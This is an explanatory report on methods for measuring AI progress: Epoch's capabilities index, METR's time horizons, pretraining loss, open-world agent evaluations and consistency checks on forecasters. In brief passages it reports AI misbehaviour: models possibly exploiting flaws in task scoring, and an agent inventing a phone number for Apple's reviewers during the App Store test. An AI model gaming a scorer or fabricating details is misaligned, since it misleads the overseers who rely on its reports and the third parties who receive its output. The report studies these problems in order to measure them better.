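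Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted the results of the following six months. It did this for the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a new index based only on mathematics, and another based on WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the WeirdML index showed none.

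Two straight lines fit those three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't give a precise growth rate. They also couldn't separate the effect of reasoning from other changes around the same time, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning.

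METR reported that Anthropic's progress has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own version of the index. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. METR had access to results for unreleased models. Infobae reports that an earlier figure from Anthropic, which excluded the newest of those models, was 1.7.

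The estimate depends considerably on METR's analytical choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may be because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

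METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. METR based its conclusion on interviews and internal records as well as the index. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the index.

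### Where the spacing comes from

These claims about acceleration depend on a point representing the same amount of capability anywhere on the index, which Gregory Lewis disputed in August 2026. He compares the index with classical IQ tests, where psychologists rank people by their total scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve. That procedure makes the gap between 85 and 100 equal to the gap between 130 and 145, but nobody has shown that the two gaps represent equal amounts of intelligence.

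The index uses a logistic curve, which makes a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark count about as much as a rise from 88 to 95 percent. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well but imply different gaps in capability between the same scores. A rise from 88 to 99 percent counts 2.6 times as much as a rise from 27 to 50 percent on the logistic curve, but only 1.9 times as much on an S-shaped curve derived from the bell curve.

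Lewis considers the choice between such curves a fairly minor problem, because the overall picture would look much the same. Models' index values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so a chart of the ranks alone would look similar too. But ranks are clearly a bad measure of speed. If a company released a greatly improved model all at once, the top rank would rise by one step, but it would rise by a hundred if the company reached the same model through a hundred small upgrades.

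The more serious problem is that the index assumes all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Suppose the best models of four successive years have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so progress is steady. If we change these values to 1, 2, 4 and 8, we can redraw each benchmark's curve so that every model keeps the same expected score. The new values fit the results exactly as well, but capability now doubles each year. Only the assumption of a shared shape rules out this second description, and without it the scores determine only the order of the models. Lewis sees little reason to think that tests as different as chess puzzles and programming tasks have curves of the same shape.

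Lewis describes a way to get meaningful intervals. If the benchmarks were carefully chosen to have the same slope, each extra unit of capability would multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, much as a rating difference does in chess. Even then, the scale would measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly.

### Testing reasoning models on reasoning

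Benchmark designers can make these problems worse without doing anything wrong. They want tests that separate current models from one another and from those expected soon, so the tests change along with the models. If progress slowed while each new benchmark was only slightly harder than the last and especially sensitive to small differences among the newest models, scores could keep rising at the same speed. The formula can separate a change in the models from a change in the slopes only if it assumes the right shape for the curves.

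Educational researchers have a similar problem when they combine tests for different school years into one scale. Depending on the method, older pupils' progress can appear to speed up or slow down, and researchers have little evidence to decide which is right. But their data is much better. A question bank may contain hundreds of items that thousands of people have answered, while the index has a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models, most of which have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

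Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could explain the 2024 acceleration. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are especially strong.

For example, suppose models improve by 5 points a year in both knowledge and reasoning until 2024, then by 2 points in knowledge and 8 in reasoning. An index that gives the two skills equal weight rises by 5 points a year throughout. If newer tests raise the weight on reasoning to 80 percent, the index rises by 6.8 points a year after 2024, an apparent acceleration of 36 percent that comes entirely from the change in weights.

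Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Without a statistical correction that pulls the slopes closer together, the newer benchmarks' slopes are about twice as steep. This is compatible with the explanation but doesn't show that it is right, because the formula already takes the slopes into account and newer tests may be steeper for other reasons. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

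### How well the index stands up

Epoch AI defends the index partly on the practical grounds that researchers can calculate it from existing results in seconds, without recruiting voters or timing people at work. The calculation doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power used to train them, yet the estimated capabilities of the leading models rise fairly steadily over time, and the ranking broadly matches people's experience of using the models.

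Ho and colleagues also checked the index against METR's time horizons. They used about 60 percent of the models to find the relation between the two measures and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62 percent. FrontierMath explained 97 percent, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

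This is good evidence that the index captures more than the peculiarities of one benchmark. It is weaker evidence about the spacing of its scores, because two scales can correlate closely even if both stretch at the same point. Lewis suspects that METR's tasks, which also combine easier and harder sets, have a fault similar to the index's.

The mathematics index also showed an acceleration, and it is a better answer to the claim about changing tests because its subject stays the same. Lewis replies that the only test in it from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40 percent lower than the newer tests, and that the bend in the trend looks smaller than on the main index. Mathematics tests can also shift towards longer chains of reasoning, so keeping the subject fixed doesn't completely solve the problem.

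Lewis and Epoch AI explain the steady progress on WeirdML differently. Lewis points out that it is a single test with a low slope, so there was no switch from shallow to steep tests that could have produced a false acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that its unusual conditions matter. Models have no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and developers haven't concentrated on training them for this. WeirdML also has only about a year of results for models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

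Epoch AI repeated its analysis with four ways of selecting and weighting the models, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The conclusions held each time, so the timing of releases is unlikely to explain them. These checks don't test whether the scale's units are equal.

The two accounts partly agree. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily use the results for training. Progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much. There is fairly strong evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming, but the claim that general capability grew almost twice as fast is much weaker, because it depends on which tests researchers wrote and on how the curve converts scores into points.

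The order of the models is more reliable, particularly when they are far apart. GPT-5 ranks well above GPT-4, and stretching parts of the scale cannot reverse that. The order is less reliable for models with similar scores. When Ho and colleagues wrote their paper, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or less than five months of progress at the average rate.

Differences in specialisation can affect such close rankings too. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which it took two numbers to explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One was close to the index, and the other, "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. If Epoch AI added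 several programming benchmarks, Claude models could rise in the ranking without getting better.

METR's comparison avoids some of these problems because it follows one company's models over a short period. But it still depends on every point on Anthropic's version of the index representing the same amount of capability. Uneven spacing could account for the whole acceleration only if a point gained since October 2025 represented about half as much capability as an earlier one. Such a large distortion would be surprising over one year, but a smaller one could make a real increase of 1.5 times appear as 1.9 times.

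### Pretraining loss

Developers can avoid having to combine tests by measuring how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data. They do this after pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, proposes this as a shared measure of AI progress.

The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average of

−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 50 percent, the loss for that token is 0.69. If p is 25 percent, it is 1.39, and a certain and correct prediction has a loss of 0. The ground truth is simply the text, so the measurement needs no expert, voter or answer key.

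OpenAI tests its models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. After OpenAI reached 0.76, its models began producing major new results in mathematics.

OpenAI expects this measure to remain informative longer than benchmarks do. Most modern benchmarks would be useless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Loss can cover a much wider range of models, although OpenAI admits that its internal code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

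However, a lower loss doesn't show what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that people don't care about text prediction in itself, and that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Lewis compares loss with human reaction time. Reaction time has real units and correlates weakly with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

Loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, observes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss alone would suggest that progress nearly stopped in that period, but Epoch AI reported an acceleration within it, based on the index.

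Loss has fallen steeply since then. OpenAI attributes the improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. According to the same commentary, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it's unclear whether the figures correct for this. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token isn't directly comparable. Comparisons between companies are harder still because they use different training data and test texts.

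Even within one company, equal reductions in loss don't necessarily represent equal progress. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. For OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 48 percent of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.6, but only 25 percent if it were 0.3. OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum.

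OpenAI also wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. A company could stay within a limit based on loss alone and still make its models much more capable through reasoning.

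## Task length and expert judgement in METR's evaluations

METR measures how hard a task is by timing skilled people on it, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a test's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it. A model's time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. A score of 60 percent means different things on different benchmarks. Human time gives tasks from several benchmarks a common unit, because people can time themselves on almost any task.

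### From people's times to a time horizon

The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays contractors to complete most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. A model attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check any runs in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring.

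METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. The index uses the same kind of curve, but here the difficulty comes from people's times. Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.7. The model should complete 67 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80 percent at about half an hour, which is its 80 percent time horizon.

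A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

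### Whose hours they are

The contractors average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task knowing little or nothing about the project. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

Witkin objects that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that the choice of people could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 if the measured times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another. A 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

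Another problem is that METR averages only the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after five, METR counts it as a two-hour task, although most people would need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. Witkin's objection therefore weakens the horizon estimates more than the trend. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the trend. For example, METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for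 the data.

### Running out of long tasks

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50 percent, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it had too few tasks that were hard enough for models to usually fail. Its enlarged set of 228 tasks had 31 that would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

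Lee reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is much further from the estimate because the model failed too few long tasks to show where its success rate falls below half. The interval overlapped with METR's interval of roughly 3 to 12 hours for the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

Because so few tasks are informative, small decisions about method can change the estimated horizons substantially. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older models less, according to METR (2026). The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4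 fell by 57 percent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six samples between two and four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its models' horizons by training them on such contests.

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but timing how long people take to complete them requires a lot of skilled work. If two people each attempted 50 tasks of 32 hours, they would need 3,200 hours in total, and some of their attempts would fail.

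METR added harder tasks with checkable answers for its next update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. On the previous set of tasks, it was 6.5 months for models since 2019, 4.3 months for those since 2023, and 2.9 months for those since 2024. The new doubling time is therefore not by itself evidence that progress has sped up. Lewis raised the separate question of whether an extra hour represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

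In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus considers a 50 percent success rate a low bar and notes that METR has no figures for 95 or 99 percent. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours at 50 percent but only about four hours at 80 percent. METR replies that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, and that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. Faulty tasks would also have a larger effect on the result.

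### Work that only people can judge

The objection that METR's tasks are too clean is harder to answer. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. None involve cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

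Epoch AI acknowledges that tasks a program can check are also the easiest to train models on, so progress on other work may be slower. METR considered only well-specified tasks when it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. How much AI can speed up research also depends partly on how good models are at less well-specified tasks, such as choosing which question to study next.

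The November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

METR's researchers are well placed to judge evaluation designs, because they design evaluations for a living and would use a good design themselves. But they judged the designs by what METR needs, and another organisation might have found a use for some of them. A result of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals the same researchers would reject, since most research ideas fail, including those of experts.

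A count of useful designs is also a poor measure of progress when the count is zero, because it treats a design that needs one more day of work the same as one that makes no sense. If models went from producing nonsensical designs to nearly usable ones in a year, the count would still be zero, which is the reverse of saturation. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is compatible with none of the designs being usable.

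In another task, the model had to score philosophical arguments, and it did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Researchers make a similar judgement when they decide whether an argument for a new approach is any good, which no experiment can settle quickly. Because two philosophers may score the same argument differently, comparing the model with people is more informative than comparing it with perfect agreement. But the model's worse result could partly reflect a difference in taste. For example, if the people in the comparison share the same training, they may all undervalue an argument that philosophers elsewhere would admire.

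METR combined measurement with expert judgement in July 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice below that budget, and the person is above it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

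METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1 percent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work. Six models then tried to beat the contest's March record, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

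Timing the training measured how much faster it became, but not whether the ideas were any good, so the contest's maintainer reviewed the models' changes. He estimated that the project could in principle adopt about 70 percent of them, though many were not very original. The evaluation designs did much worse, perhaps because the contest supplies a clear goal and a strong starting point. A model designing a new evaluation must first decide what is worth measuring.

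### Success on companies' own research

Companies can also record how often AI completes the real tasks their staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such records that the time-horizon chart badly misrepresents real work. He estimates that the tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, but METR did not measure those horizons. They come from a rule of thumb that a model's 80 percent horizon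 doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

The choice of 80 percent also has a large effect. OpenAI's two success rates for each month are enough for a rough version of METR's curve, if we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges:

| Month | Length at 50 percent success | Length at 80 percent success |
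|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The last column is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, although it happens to match Naam's figure for OpenAI. The horizon hardly grew at 80 percent, but at 50 percent it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The gap in level is also smaller at 50 percent, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours in the table, though the two figures may be for different models.

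A gap of that size would not have surprised METR, which knew, as Naam acknowledges, that an expert in a particular field could finish many of its tasks perhaps up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. OpenAI's staff are experts working on their own projects, so a task that takes them two hours might take one of METR's contractors as long as 20 hours. However, Naam's 80 percent success rate is more relevant to a manager who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and the companies' records at that rate are sobering.

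Success at OpenAI also depends a lot on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If tasks of the same length differ this much, length alone is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. The 80 percent horizon may be so short because agents fail at some kinds of task even when those tasks take a person only a few minutes.

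The companies' records also have weaknesses. The task lengths and success rates are estimates, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Staff may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

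### Open-world evaluations

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks. He had already proposed going further. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent a few long, messy real-world tasks and closely reading its logs, instead of calculating one score from hundreds of tasks. People may step in when something irrelevant to the test, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent.

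In their first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

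The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A program that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a success and missed the invented number. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers.

A test like this is meant to give early warning of what agents can do under good conditions. It suits tasks that are too expensive to repeat. In one experiment, for example, Anthropic's agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, at a cost of about $20,000. Such a test differs from a benchmark in degree. GDPval comes close to an open-world evaluation when experts compare the deliverables, but a version that uses a model as the judge is much more like an ordinary benchmark.

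Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method can't cleanly rank models. If one agent would succeed at a task 60 percent of the time and another 30 percent, and each tries it once, only the better agent succeeds in 42 percent of cases. In 12 percent only the worse agent succeeds, and in the rest the two get the same result. Repeating the task would help, but at $20,000 an attempt few researchers could afford it. Differences in how much people help the agents can also make the comparison less clear, so Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to document every intervention.

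Experts need a lot of time to read the logs and may still miss something, because the record of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Publishing the logs lets other researchers look for what the first readers missed. Comparing agents over time is also difficult, because an agent given the same task a year later may find a description online of how the first agent did it.

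## Checking consistency when no one can mark the answers

An expert who reads an agent's log may miss a mistake, and on some questions no expert knows the right answer. But if two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such contradictions to find errors in systems whose individual answers people can't verify.

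A consistency check needs a rule that links the true answers to related questions. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If the second forecast is only 40 percent, at least one of the two is wrong, although nobody can tell which. Forecasts can still be wrong however many of these checks they pass.

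### Chess, forecasts and court decisions

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than people do, so people can't reliably mark its judgement of a difficult position. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 200,000 positions. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions.

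They also checked 400,000 positions from a database of games. The engine's rating of a position is already based on the best play, so it should hardly change after the engine's recommended move. It changed by more than 0.05 in 19.5 percent of cases. In one position from a master-level game, the recommended move was a blunder, and playing it cut Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances from 68 percent to zero.

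Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. When the researchers used a program to look for positions that would confuse the engine, they found up to nine times as many large failures as with random positions. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that the testing wasn't thorough enough to find the failures.

For forecasts, they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

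| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100 percent | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only rise or only fall, such as the 100-metre record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large violations. The researchers also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its failures on negation fell to 2.9 percent, but its results on rewording and Bayes' rule did not improve.

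Bail decisions are hard to mark because nobody learns what a jailed suspect would have done if released. But a judge who would refuse a suspect bail should still refuse it if the same suspect had committed more crimes. GPT-3.5 Turbo broke this rule for 78 of 1,560 suspects, or 5 percent. That low rate doesn't show that its decisions are good, since a model that refused bail to everyone would never break the rule.

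A second legal model predicted whether cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

### What a passed check can't show

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and its negation 50 percent. Exactly one of them will happen, so the true probabilities add up to 100 percent and at least one forecast is wrong. The forecaster would also lose money by betting on these numbers. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and always pay back $1.

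The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of forecasts avoids every guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if the forecasts fit a single probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes scoring language models by the size of the guaranteed loss. If a model's forecasts allow no such loss, no further test of the same forecasts can show that they are incoherent. But Andrews stresses that coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

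A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question and its negation always passes the negation check, but its answers are uninformative. Rules that link more questions can catch it. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, its probabilities for them add up to 150 percent instead of 100. But a forecaster that gives each candidate a one-third chance passes this check, and so does one that gives the least popular candidate a 100 percent chance and the others zero.

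### Comparing consistency with later outcomes

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Researchers can therefore score forecasters for consistency without knowing the outcomes, then use the outcomes to see whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using eight language models and ten consistency rules. Their questions came from prediction websites and news articles and were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended.

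They measured inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure to win by betting against the forecasts in a particular kind of market. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its negation q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Forecasts of 60 and 50 percent score 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also have a sum ten points away from 100, but they score 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 100 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

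For accuracy they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The table shows how closely different measures correlated with the Brier score. A positive figure for a rule means that the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate:

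| Measure | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The rule in the first row did best. It also catches a forecaster that always says 50 percent, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Its 0.92 is the highest of ten figures, so luck probably raised it, but a similar rule with three events reached 0.78 and 0.75. The negation rule's result was in the wrong direction on the news questions.

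The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did. A second way of measuring violations did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When they adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy a rule, it became more consistent on that rule, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Training a model to pass the checks could therefore make them useless as a guide to accuracy.

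Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can score a model on them today, but until the outcomes are known, they can't tell whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years as it did over a few months.

### Newer forecasters

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple rules, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 with web search broke such rules. Its forecasts for an event and its negation should have added up to 100 percent, but the root-mean-square error was about 22 percentage points. The researchers' system asked GPT-5.1 each question separately, which makes it harder to keep the answers consistent than when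 a model sees all the outcomes together.

Yuan and colleagues use an example to show why removing a contradiction doesn't always improve accuracy. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45 percent removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50 and 40 percent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

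A smaller model was trained to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This cut violations by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 percent, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the evidence in the reasoning. A language model without this training removed every violation but made the Brier score 4 percent worse.

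Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on the outcomes of about 52,000 questions drawn from the news. Its long-term forecasts became more consistent, although the training rewarded only accuracy and calibrated confidence.

Another rule is that nobody should be able to predict from a starting forecast whether it will rise or fall. A forecaster who says 80 percent today but expects to say 90 percent tomorrow should say 90 percent now. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' beliefs shifted further in the direction they already leaned. A score of 0.1 means that, on average, a belief that starts at 80 percent moves up by six points more than one that starts at 20 percent. The score was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step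 reasoning.

On forecasting questions, models with worse scores on this measure also had worse Brier scores. This link did not appear when models predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. The bias was larger on questions about values, where no later outcome can show whether the score tracks good judgement. A model whose estimates never change, whatever the evidence, gets a perfect score of zero.

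### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

All these rules compare one system's answers with each other. Peer prediction, a method that economists developed for surveys and online reviews, compares answers from different respondents. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what others say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of another respondent's answer before and after seeing the answer under test. The score is

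ln(probability after) − ln(probability before)

averaged over the other respondents. If the probability rises from 20 to 40 percent, the answer earns ln 2, or 0.69. If it falls to 10 percent, the answer loses 0.69. An answer that carries no information leaves the probability unchanged and earns nothing, so saying 50 percent to everything no longer pays.

This differs from rewarding agreement with the majority. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often use the correct answer to guess where others will go wrong.

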